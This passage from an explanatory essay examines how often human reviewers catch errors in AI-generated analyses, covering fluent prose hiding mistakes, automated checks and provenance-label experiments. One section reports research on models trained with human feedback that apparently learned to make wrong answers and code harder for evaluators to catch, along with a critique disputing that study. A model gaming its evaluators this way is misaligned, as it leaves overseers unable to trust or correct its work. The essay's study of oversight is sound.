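But the readings may not be independent. A reviewer who doesn't know that the table contains a total row will miss the error in the tenth analysis for the same reason as in the first. In the extreme case, ten readings are no more likely to catch the error than one, and the chance stays at 17%. That is still better on average than 3.4%, but there is an 83% chance that all fifty analyses go out with the same error. If the firm adds the results together, the errors won't cancel out.

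A second reviewer faces a milder version of this problem, as Panko's groups did. Bishop and McDaid combined the results of every possible trio of students and found that a trio would have corrected 81% of the errors on average, compared with 58% for one student. If the students' misses had been independent, the figure would have been 93%. The trios never actually worked together, so the shortfall must come from students missing the same errors, not from discussions in which correct finds were dropped. A second reader with different knowledge, such as someone who maintains the sales database, could add more than another analyst would.

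Running the AI again has the same weakness. Suppose 10 of 100 analyses are wrong, and a second run repeats the mistake in 8 of them. Comparing the two runs exposes the other 2 errors. The runs agree on the remaining 98 analyses, of which 8 are wrong, so the share of wrong analyses falls only from 10% to about 8%. Reruns work much better on mistakes that appear in only some runs. The impossible growth rates in Huang and colleagues' study appeared in a minority of runs, so a second run would usually have exposed them.

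### Cheaper checking

The best reply to the worry about volume is that AI also makes checking cheaper. Aurigemma and Panko point out that testing a complex spreadsheet may require a second spreadsheet to show what the answers should be. Few offices would pay a person to build everything twice, but an AI system can redo an analysis, write tests for it and compare the totals with last month's at little cost. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites an argument by Monperrus that inspection by agents will replace human code review. It also notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve them.

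How good would automatic checks have to be? Suppose they run on all fifty analyses and catch a share a of the errors, and the employee then reads ten analyses properly and catches 60% of what remains in them. The effective rate is

E = a + (1 − a) × 12%

To bring the detection rate back to 60%, the checks must catch about 55% of all errors. That seems within reach for some kinds of error, since the best AI reviewer in Litvak's test caught 71% of planted errors. But the 55% figure assumes that the errors the checks miss are as easy for the employee to find as the ones they catch. If the checks catch the easy errors, they need to catch more than 55%. Even at a 60% detection rate, 40 errors would remain among the fifty analyses, compared with 8 among ten before. To keep the number at 8, the checks and the employee together would have to catch 92% of errors.

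Checks also take up human time when they raise false alarms. If they raise one per analysis and the employee needs twelve minutes to dismiss each, the false alarms take up the whole ten hours and leave no time for reading.

The checks must also be able to detect when the analysis is wrong. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the agent was reviewing its own work in 94% of the conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-made code. An agent that misread the question may write tests that confirm the misreading. Comparing the analysis with the firm's accounts, or having someone else restate the question for a different model, is more likely to expose a mistake shared by the analysis and its tests, though different models can also make the same mistake.

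Easier checking is therefore most likely to make up for the greater number of analyses when they recur and have a known right answer, such as monthly sales that must match the ledger. A person can set up a check once and reuse it each time. Easier checking helps least with one-off questions where the hard part is choosing the right data or method, because someone still has to understand each question before judging the answer. For those, the manager may do better to ask for fewer analyses.

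## Fluent presentation and the loss of warning signs

When an employee has time to read only some of the week's analyses, an easy way to choose is by how they look. A chart without units, or three spellings of one customer's name, suggests that the author was in a hurry and may also have got a join wrong. Language models seldom make such visible mistakes, even when their numbers are wrong, so a reviewer who relied on these signs loses a warning.

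Fluency here means how polished and easy to read a piece of work is, whether or not it is correct. The sentence "Sales in the north fell by 4% as repeat orders weakened" reads just as well if the true fall was 14%. Fluency is also separate from stated confidence, since both smooth and clumsy sentences can express doubt or certainty. A fluent analysis may not explain how the author reached the result, while a poorly written note such as "212 rows no region, left out" gives a reviewer something to check.

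### What a warning sign is worth

At a hypothetical firm, 20% of the analyses people produce are wrong, and 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones are untidy. Out of 100 analyses, 28 are untidy, and 12 of those are wrong. The other 72 are tidy, and 8 of those are wrong. So 43% of untidy analyses are wrong, compared with 11% of tidy ones.

Now suppose that an AI system also gets 20% of its analyses wrong, but its output is untidy 5% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Tidy and untidy analyses are then both wrong 20% of the time, so the reviewer can't use how the work looks to judge whether it is likely to be wrong.

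This matters most when nobody has time to read every analysis. Suppose the employee can read 28 of the 100 human analyses and picks the untidy ones, which include 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If the employee catches 60% of the wrong analyses they read, they will find about 7. Any 28 of the AI analyses contain 5.6 wrong ones on average, and the employee would find about 3 of those. The share of all wrong analyses caught falls from 36% to 17%, although the employee is just as good at checking the analyses they read.

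The employee might also still find tidiness reassuring. Someone who thinks a tidy AI analysis has an 11% chance of being wrong, when the real chance is 20%, will require too much evidence before flagging it. In the signal detection model, with a d′ of 2 and misses and false alarms equally bad, that mistake lowers the detection rate from 62% to about 48%.

Neither effect gives much reason to lower the published 60% detection rate for spreadsheets. Researchers had planted most of those errors, so wrong formulas weren't especially likely to appear alongside an untidy layout. The participants also didn't have to choose which spreadsheets to open. Natural errors could have come with other signs of carelessness, but Aurigemma and Panko's students found them no more often than other people had found planted ones. The argument about warning signs applies better to a baseline that a firm measures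 on its own staff's work, because those reviewers know from experience what a rushed analysis looks like.

### Elaborate writing and weak research

The best evidence that the presentation of human work can reflect its quality, and that language models change this, comes from scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). To estimate which authors had used a language model, they compared the words in each abstract with those in older abstracts and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those older abstracts. For preprints posted since 2023, they looked at how complex the writing was and whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

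Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of a language model, but less likely if a model had probably helped to write them. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference in 2024. The pattern also held for promotional language.

In the invented example the warning sign stopped working, but here it reversed. A reversed sign is still informative, because a reviewer who knew about it could become more suspicious of elaborate prose in papers written with a model. It is unclear why the sign reversed. Authors with weak results may have used the model more, and if so, the pattern might not appear in an office where an AI system writes up every analysis.

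The researchers' main measure also captures complexity rather than fluency. It rises with longer sentences and words, so a high score means that a text is harder to read. The study shows that a surface feature can correlate with quality in human writing but not in writing produced with a model's help. It doesn't show that the same is true of tidiness in a data analysis.

These results are also hard to use as evidence that polish misleads reviewers. Kusumegi and colleagues write that complex model-generated language often disguises weak research, but they measured quality by peer reviewers' decisions and scores. If elaborate prose had fooled those reviewers, the elaborate model-assisted papers should have done better than the plain ones, but they did worse. The reviewers therefore seem to have judged reasonably well even though elaborate prose no longer indicated good research. However, the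 comparison is observational, and the method misses authors who heavily edited the model's text.

### Long explanations and convincing ones

An experiment on answer length is a clearer case of presentation affecting judgment. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers to test questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one part of the study, 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some answers came with no explanation, only a statement of how sure the model was.

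Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance, while guessing would give 50%. In signal detection terms, longer explanations made people more willing to accept an answer without changing their sensitivity.

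Most participants knew little about the question topics, so they had to rely on the explanation. An employee who can open the data and recalculate a total has much more evidence to judge by. The result applies best to someone who approves an analysis after reading only the write-up.

People also trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. On these, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the models' ordinary explanations. A statement of doubt could therefore replace untidiness as a warning sign, but only if the AI system expresses more doubt about the answers it is more likely to get wrong.

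Training could also remove warning signs more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to get high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook some kinds of error, the model can score well by making errors of those kinds.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported that evaluators rejected a smaller share of two small models' wrong answers after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy. In the programming experiment, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. They rejected 70% of the wrong programs that the model wrote before the training but only 52% of those it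 wrote afterwards. In one of two experiments with questions about long passages, evaluators had three minutes for each answer, and the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 59% to 35%.

The evaluators' comments suggest that they had lost some useful warning signs. Before the training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After the training, its arguments were more consistent. The programmers had often looked first for code that would fail on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind.

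However, this experiment is no longer good evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. The evaluators may have accepted more of the wrong answers they saw, but the bugs could explain why those answers were so misleading.

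The general worry doesn't depend on this experiment, because a training process that rewards work for looking right to a hurried judge can't penalise errors the judge misses. These results can't show how much this affects current models.

### Correcting fluent translations

Translation researchers have come closer to testing the effect of fluency itself. They can mark the errors in a machine translation, give it to people to correct, and count how many errors remain. Machine translations have also become much more fluent within a few years, so researchers can compare results from before and after the change.

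Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeated a 2014 experiment after Google had replaced its translation system with a more fluent one based on neural networks. In each experiment, a different group of Japanese students corrected Google's translation of the same 486-word English text. The students corrected 78% of the 31 major errors in the old system's translation and 68% of the 10 in the new system's.

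The students' final text still had fewer major errors with the new translation, an average of 3.2 compared with 6.9 with the old one. If they had corrected the same share of errors as in the old translation, they would have left about 2.2, so the lower correction rate left about one more error per student. In the conclusion, Yamada treats the difference in rates as not statistically significant.

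A change in the mix of errors could by itself have lowered the rate, so fluency may not be the cause. The same two sentences gave students the most trouble in both experiments, while two others that had been difficult in 2014 caused no trouble in the new version. The new system had mostly eliminated easily noticed errors, such as untranslated words and faulty grammar. The remaining errors were more like the students' own and were most often mistranslations. The rate falls in the same way when a data analysis agent repairs its own crashes before review.

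Correcting an error also takes more than noticing it. The new system wrote that Jobs "became a member" of *Toy Story*, when the film had credited him as executive producer. Some students changed this to say that he had invested money, which was also wrong. They had noticed the error, but their failed corrections still lower their correction rate.

In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5.0 translate the same British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied, natural-sounding French. Twelve master's students in translation each corrected one version. Those with the plain version missed 49% of its 31 errors, and those with the more idiomatic version missed 71% of its 24. This left slightly more of the original errors in the more idiomatic version, about 17 compared with 15.

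The editorial referred to a war that had horrified "European populations". The idiomatic French version said the war had shocked public opinion, leaving out "European", and three of the six students who worked on it did not restore the word. The French sentence sounds complete without it, so only a comparison with the English would reveal the omission.

This study is the most direct evidence that fluency can hide errors, but it is very small. Each version had only six students, and some students with the plain text missed a larger share of errors than some with the idiomatic text. The two versions also contained different errors, and the researchers considered some of those in the idiomatic version more serious.

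Even if the difference is real, it could have more than one cause. The students may have trusted the idiomatic French because it sounded good. Its sentences also followed the English less closely, which makes a line-by-line comparison harder. The plain version needed more rewriting, which may have kept the students' attention on the text. An office could lose the same benefit if AI-generated analyses arrive already polished, since an employee who has to tidy up a colleague's analysis before sending it out must read it.

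Scourneau and De Faria Pires also cite earlier work in which students nearly ignored the source text when they didn't have to read it first, and corrected the translation as if it stood alone. A reviewer of an AI-generated analysis can likewise read a smooth write-up without opening the code. A clumsy sentence might have led the reviewer to check the code to find out what the author meant.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student*, Li and Daems (2025) gave 16 students English translations of two short Chinese texts, one translated by a person and the other by DeepL, a machine translation system. They matched the human and machine versions of each text so that both contained eight errors with the same total severity. They scored each student's corrections on a scale where 1 meant fixing every error without adding any.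 On the literary text, students averaged 0.30 for the machine translation and 0.01 for the human one. On the news text, they averaged 0.21 for the machine translation and 0.12 for the human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

So the machine's errors were, if anything, easier to correct than the human's. This may be because the machine version of the literary text had twice as many errors of meaning as the human version, and Li and Daems think those are easier to spot than errors of style. The machine translations also weren't especially fluent. Most students who received them recognised them as machine-made, usually because the wording was too literal.

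Both studies fit the idea that awkward wording prompts people to look more closely. In one, a machine produced the awkward translation and a person produced the smoother one. In the other, a machine produced both. If this reading is right, fluency matters more than whether a person or a machine did the translating, and an AI system that writes awkwardly could be easier to check than a colleague who writes fluently. This reading is only plausible, because the two studies included just 28 students in total.

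Reviewers' beliefs about who wrote the work may also affect how they review it. Li and Daems describe a 2020 experiment by Daems and Macken in which professional translators corrected human and machine translations. The researchers misled some of the translators about which kind they had. The translators made the most changes, and the greatest improvements, to machine translations they believed a person had written.

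Fluent output doesn't mislead everyone. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) had 20 students use ChatGPT to translate a short German news item about inflation into Spanish and then correct the result. The students tended to trust fluent wording even when it subtly changed the meaning, but eight handed in translations in which the researchers found no errors. ChatGPT gave each student a slightly different text, so some of the eight may have had less to correct.

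### When tidiness helps the reviewer

Polish can also make errors easier to find, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. After the training, the model's wrong programs misled evaluators more, and they had fewer separate, named functions and more complicated branching. In one case, the untrained model had put its mistake inside a short function called "check", where evaluators could easily locate it. The trained model wrote nested loops instead. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on a few tests of their own, and the wrong program passed them all. The bugs in the training may explain why the model wrote such code, but people still found it harder to check.

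Tidy code could help in the same way with data analysis. If an agent puts each join in its own named step and prints the number of rows before and after, a reviewer can easily see that 10,000 rows have become 20,000. The manager can ask for this. Well-written paragraphs about the results don't help the reviewer find a bad join, and if longer write-ups work like the longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, they may make the reviewer more likely to accept the bad join.

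Another objection is that untidiness was never a very good warning. The loss does depend heavily on the invented figures. If untidiness appeared in 30% of wrong human analyses instead of 60%, and still in 20% of correct ones, an untidy analysis would be wrong 27% of the time and a tidy one 18%, so losing the sign would hardly matter. People also overlook blemishes or don't think them worth mentioning. In the study by Li and Daems, the human translation of the literary text contained the misspelling "calender", and only one of the eight students who read it mentioned this when explaining who or what they thought had translated it.

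A firm could test whether untidiness was a useful warning sign in its own work. Someone would sort a set of old analyses into tidy and untidy without knowing which ones were later found to contain mistakes. If the ones with mistakes were no untidier than the rest, the firm would lose no useful warning sign when an AI system makes every analysis tidy.

Reviewers may also learn to ignore polish. The peer reviewers in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues apparently did not reward elaborate prose in model-assisted papers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they had learned to ignore polish. To learn that, reviewers have to find out about errors in polished work they approved, and office reviewers often don't.

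Ignoring polish would also solve only part of the problem. In the invented example, a reviewer who stopped finding tidiness reassuring would again catch 62% of the wrong analyses they read, instead of 48%, but still couldn't tell which 28 of the 100 AI analyses to read.

To replace untidiness as a warning sign, the reviewer needs a new sign that is associated with AI mistakes. Two runs of the same analysis might disagree, or the agent's log might show many repairs to its code. If such a sign appeared in 60% of wrong AI analyses and 20% of correct ones, it would be just as informative as untidiness was in the human analyses. But it would not be visible in the finished write-up, so the firm would have to keep the logs and let reviewers read them.

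## What reviewers expect of an AI's mistakes

Hardly any reviewers recalculate every step of an analysis. They check the steps where they expect mistakes, and those expectations come from a mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the author goes wrong. Most reviewers formed this model from their colleagues' work and their own.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check only half the steps, picks the hard half and catches 75% of the errors there. If 80% of the errors are in hard steps, the detection rate is 0.8 × 75% = 60%. If the errors are spread evenly over hard and easy steps, the rate is 0.5 × 75% = 37.5%, even though the reviewer is just as skilled and careful. The rate falls more than ten points below 60% if fewer than two-thirds of the errors are in hard steps.

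Checking every step quickly may or may not find more errors than checking only the hard half carefully. If halving the time per step also halves the catch rate, from 75% to 37.5%, the reviewer finds 37.5% of the errors wherever they are, which is no better than checking only the hard half, even when errors are spread evenly. But the first few minutes on a step may well be the most productive. If the reviewer still catches 50% of errors in half the time, checking everything is better whenever fewer than two-thirds of the errors are in hard steps. To choose between the two, the reviewer needs some idea of where this author's errors are.

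### Whether AI mistakes cluster

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that experience with people's mistakes is a poor guide to AI's. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they are wrong. A firm that uses a model for a business problem has to check that the model understands what makes a product profitable and also be sure that it "won't forget what money is".

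Spot checks are more efficient when errors cluster. For example, an analysis might have five sections of ten steps each and five errors in total. The reviewer checks two random steps in each section, recognises any error there, and reads the whole section after finding one. If all five errors are in the same section, the reviewer has a 78% chance of finding at least one of them and then finds the rest, so the average detection rate is 78%. If each section has one error, the average rate is only 20%. The reviewer reads about the same amount in both cases, 16 to 18 steps on average.

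Schneier and Sanders give examples but no measurements, and the 2026 tests of data analysis agents don't support the idea that mistakes fall at random. In the studies by Xu, Hasegawa and Huang and their colleagues, errors clustered in certain datasets and kinds of step, and repeated runs of one agent made the same omissions. A reviewer could use these patterns to find errors, but would first have to learn where the errors cluster.

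It is less clear whether AI mistakes cluster where a reviewer would look anyway. Shi and colleagues found that stronger models mostly went wrong in choosing statistical methods and judging how variables were related, which most reviewers would consider hard steps. Leaving out a filter or counting a total row twice seems more like a mistake in an easy step. Current systems make both kinds of mistake, so the detection rate of the reviewer who checks only the hard half could be near 60%, near 37.5% or lower.

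The claim about signs of ignorance has held up better. Yan and colleagues' agent usually gave no sign that anything was wrong when it failed. But people don't always signal ignorance either. The researchers who recorded zero terrorist attacks for countries their data didn't cover presumably didn't know there was a problem to report.

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some odd behaviour of language models is fairly human. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it can in an opinion poll, and some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. They also suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words, because it won't get annoyed as a person would. Repeating the question won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

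### From one answer to the next

Someone who reviews an AI system's work every week will gradually learn what it gets wrong. How quickly and accurately they learn depends on what they infer from each success or failure. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such inferences. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles.

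Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's beliefs, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to. They also trained a small language model to predict when people would revise an estimate. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, the model distinguished them correctly 81% of the time, so people evidently generalise in fairly consistent ways.

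The model's wrong answers influenced people more than its right ones. For random pairs of questions, the predicted chance that someone would revise an estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Seeing the model get an easy question right hardly changed people's view of how it would do on a hard one, but they were more likely to revise that view when it got the easy question wrong. Vafa and colleagues warn that this is their reading of examples and doesn't hold for every pair.

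So people don't seem to trust an AI system with hard steps just because it has done easy ones correctly. The more worrying inference is from hard steps to easy ones. In one example, the Llama 2 model correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar people would spend. Participants who saw this became more confident that it could do a short piece of arithmetic, which it then got wrong. A reviewer who has confirmed that the regression in a sales analysis is right might likewise skip checking that the regional totals add up, a shortcut that usually works with a human analyst.

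Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' real answers. GPT-4 scored best when misplaced trust and misplaced doubt counted equally, but worst when misplaced trust counted 99 times as much. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The scores at that setting were very close, though. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, came top with 0.392. These scores depend almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong, and imply that people would have given either model a slightly over 60% chance of answering them correctly. The result is better evidence that people couldn't foresee any model's failures than that GPT-4 was especially misleading. All eight models are also long out of date, and participants judged a model from a single answer, while an employee sees hundreds.

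### What analysts choose to check

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professionals at a software company decide what to check in analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early data analysis assistant. Eight of the ten tasks contained errors that the assistant had made itself. For instance, when asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, it left out everything sold under the name "Nivea Men".

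In 41 of 52 reviews, the analysts began by reading the assistant's explanation or code to find out what it had done. Many turned to the data only when something looked wrong. On 31 occasions they noticed a possible problem and kept checking, and on 17 of these they went on to examine the data.

Starting with the procedure works better for some errors than others. Two analysts noticed from the explanation that the assistant had filtered the data in the wrong order. But a step that selects the brand "Nivea" looks correct in both the explanation and the code, and only someone who looks at the table and sees the other brand name can spot the problem. Many of the missing filters in Hasegawa and colleagues' tests are probably like this, so a reviewer who opens the data only after becoming suspicious could miss them.

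Analysts' backgrounds also affected what they checked. A software engineer wanted to go straight to the code, while someone from finance compared the tables. Another participant was reassured because the assistant had taken the steps they would have taken. This comparison is a reasonable test of a colleague's plan, but it can't reveal a mistake the reviewer would have made too.

Experts can make the same mistakes as an AI system. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate in view. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when these agreed with their own initial errors.

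In 2026, Hugie and colleagues observed ten biologists using Claude Science, Anthropic's agent for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. All ten judged the agent's work by inspecting images, which is also how they check ordinary software. If a program has drawn outlines around cells, for example, they lay the outlines over the original image to see whether the outlines match the cells.

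The agent made that familiar check harder. It produced 75 charts and pictures across the ten sessions, none of them interactive, so four of the biologists opened their data in a separate image viewer. After a failed first attempt, one needed 24 minutes to get a usable view. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran. One of these eight said they would stop it because they couldn't tell what it was doing, then looked at the processed image in the viewer and decided it was fine.

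Neither study provides a detection rate. Gu and colleagues wanted to see how people check, and they had put an error in the tutorial to make everyone alert. Hugie and colleagues point out that checking a result doesn't establish that it is correct. The two studies do suggest that people bring their existing habits to AI work. This worked well for the biologists, because they could see in the image whether a boundary was wrong, no matter who drew it. The manager's staff can similarly check a sales total against the ledger, but they have no such reference for judging whether the agent chose the right customers to compare.

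### The same work under different labels

To test how much reviewers' beliefs about the author matter, researchers can have everyone review the same analysis and vary only its provenance label, a statement that a person or an AI made the work. This is the same setup as the earlier thought experiment with two identical analyses. Comparing reviews of human and AI-generated analyses can't isolate the effect of these beliefs, because the analyses themselves differ in so many ways.

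*Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. The grade was always either too harsh (the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8) or too lenient (the student had only one right and deserved a 2). The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

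| Grade of 5 was | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers removed roughly 54% of a three-point harsh grading error when they thought a colleague had made it and 47% when they thought an AI had. The widely reported 22% difference comes from comparing teachers after adjusting for subject, county and personal characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%.

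For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference, but that comparison alone is too uncertain to rule out an effect as big as the one for harsh grades. In a combined analysis, Goulas and colleagues found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

This experiment measured whether teachers corrected an error, not whether they detected it. A checklist marked each of the student's answers as right or wrong, so working out the proper grade took a few seconds. A teacher who left the 5 in place may have seen that it was too low and decided not to overrule it. The manager's staff could likewise notice an odd figure but leave it in place because they assume the AI had a reason for it.

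It isn't clear why the teachers deferred more to harsh grades. Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The teachers' ratings are only partly consistent with this, because they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both kinds of grade, though the difference was smaller for harsh grades. They also gave these ratings after grading. If the explanation is right, a cautious-looking AI forecast might get less scrutiny than an optimistic one, but the experiment didn't include forecasts.

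Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked 28 people from a university to check and repair Java code written by GitHub's Copilot, and told half of them where the code came from. The informed group was better at finding and fixing problems. They also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a heavier workload. The others often didn't realise that an AI had written the code.

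Tang and colleagues' experiment is unusually relevant because it used real AI errors, but all nine pieces of code contained at least one. If knowing that an AI wrote the code simply made people readier to call any code wrong, they would have done better here and raised more false alarms on correct code. With 14 people in each group, a few strong programmers could also have affected the result. The comparison group was told nothing about who wrote the code, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when reviewers believe that a person wrote it.

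An experiment that includes correct work can show whether reviewers are judging better or are just more suspicious. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants accept or reject a code change that was either correct or incorrect and was labeled as written by a person or an AI. They found no statistically supported effect of the label on people's decisions. Reviewers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the surrounding code was complex, whichever label they saw.

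The label may have an effect that a study of 385 people was too small to detect. If about half of them judged an incorrect change, and half of those saw each label, the study compared two groups of fewer than a hundred. A difference of up to about 14 percentage points between groups of that size could easily be chance. The manager needs the baseline to be right to within ten points, so the study could have missed an effect large enough to matter. Complexity still looks like the more pressing concern, since its effect was large enough to detect.

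### Ratings, attention and preferences

Other label experiments measured reactions that may not affect whether reviewers find errors. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, labeled with the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. But engineers rated the same code higher when they believed a senior colleague had written it.

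Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, eight in total. Butler and colleagues could have compared detection rates under the two labels, but they report the number of comments, not whether they identified the bugs. Two comments about variable names count the same as two that identify bugs. Some participants left no comments on faulty code, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

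The label also described a person who had used AI, so the engineers still had a human author to hold responsible. Some engineers may not have noticed the label. In a subset of the written feedback, 28 of 238 responses mentioned AI when the label disclosed its use, compared with 7 of 236 when it did not.

Earlier studies did find a penalty for using AI. In one that Butler and colleagues describe, reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not taken up AI themselves. By contrast, 98% of the participants at Microsoft used AI to write code. If familiarity explains the difference, the effect of an AI label will vary between workplaces and probably shrink as more people use AI, so an experiment from a few years ago is a poor guide to the effect now.

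Eye tracking gives a more direct view of what reviewers attend to. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four short Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. They rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled for some participants and not for others.

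Participants looked longer at labeled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but the distance their eyes jumped between points hardly changed. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of thorough reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time without being more thorough. The label may have attracted some of that attention for other reasons, since it highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, which 14 participants used in their review.

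The researchers planted faults in the files but deliberately didn't score whether anyone found them. Looking longer could improve detection. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but they may have looked longer because they had already found the bugs. If working hours are fixed, a reviewer who takes 60% longer over each analysis gets through only 62.5% as many. To catch as many errors in total as before, the reviewer's detection rate would have to rise from 60% to 96%.

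A preference for human work can also appear after someone has judged the work itself. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two fixes for a security flaw, both written by language models. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the fixes and let them reconsider. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, though they had learned nothing new about the code, and a few admitted that the label was the reason. Most participants ignored it. This shows a bias in some people's choices, but both fixes had passed the relevant tests, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would help anyone reject a faulty one.

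### What reviewers say they would do

When researchers ask people directly, the effect of AI authorship looks much larger. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% said they would initially trust an AI-written change less than a human-written one. If they still had doubts after a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, versus 19% for a human-written one. They would also rely less on tests for AI-written changes. About 55% said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one.

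That last answer is sensible, because an AI system's tests can share its misreading of the request. Respondents made a similar distinction between kinds of change. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. The difference between AI-written and human-written changes was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. For refactoring, 146 people were less willing to accept the AI-written change than the human-written one, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. Hidden side effects are a particular risk in refactoring, and existing tests may not reveal them.

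However, the survey put the questions about human and AI work side by side, always with the human version first. This layout encourages different answers, and Rahman and colleagues say the differences in willingness are an upper limit on the effect of authorship alone. Respondents may also have imagined different changes, such as a small fix from a trusted colleague and a large one from an unfamiliar agent.

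People may also not do what they say. The Greek teachers thought that the AI was less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet they let more of its harsh errors stand. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says that distrust did not make them more vigilant. This doesn't refute the survey, because teachers grading work may behave differently from software developers reviewing code. But if staff say they are especially careful with AI work, their manager still knows very little about how many errors they catch.

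### What a label alone can explain

The evidence on AI labels and stated AI authorship covers several different outcomes:

| Study | People | Outcome | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 28 | Finding and repairing bugs | Better |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 | Accepting or rejecting changes | No supported effect |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 | Correcting a visible error | Worse for harsh grades |
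| Khojah and colleagues | 32 | Eye movements | Longer looking |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 | Ratings and comment counts | No detected effect |
| Iannone and colleagues | 125 | Preference between two fixes | Some switched away |
| Rahman and colleagues | 239 | Stated intentions | More caution |

Only the experiments by Tang and Singh and their colleagues tested whether reviewers dealt correctly with faults that nobody had pointed out. One found an improvement in a small group, and the other found no clear change. The largest harmful effect was for harsh grades, where the label reduced correction by about 7 percentage points, or 10 after adjustment. That is around the manager's margin, but the teachers didn't have to search for anything. So a label alone probably can't explain a fall in detection from 60% to 30%, and it might even raise the rate.

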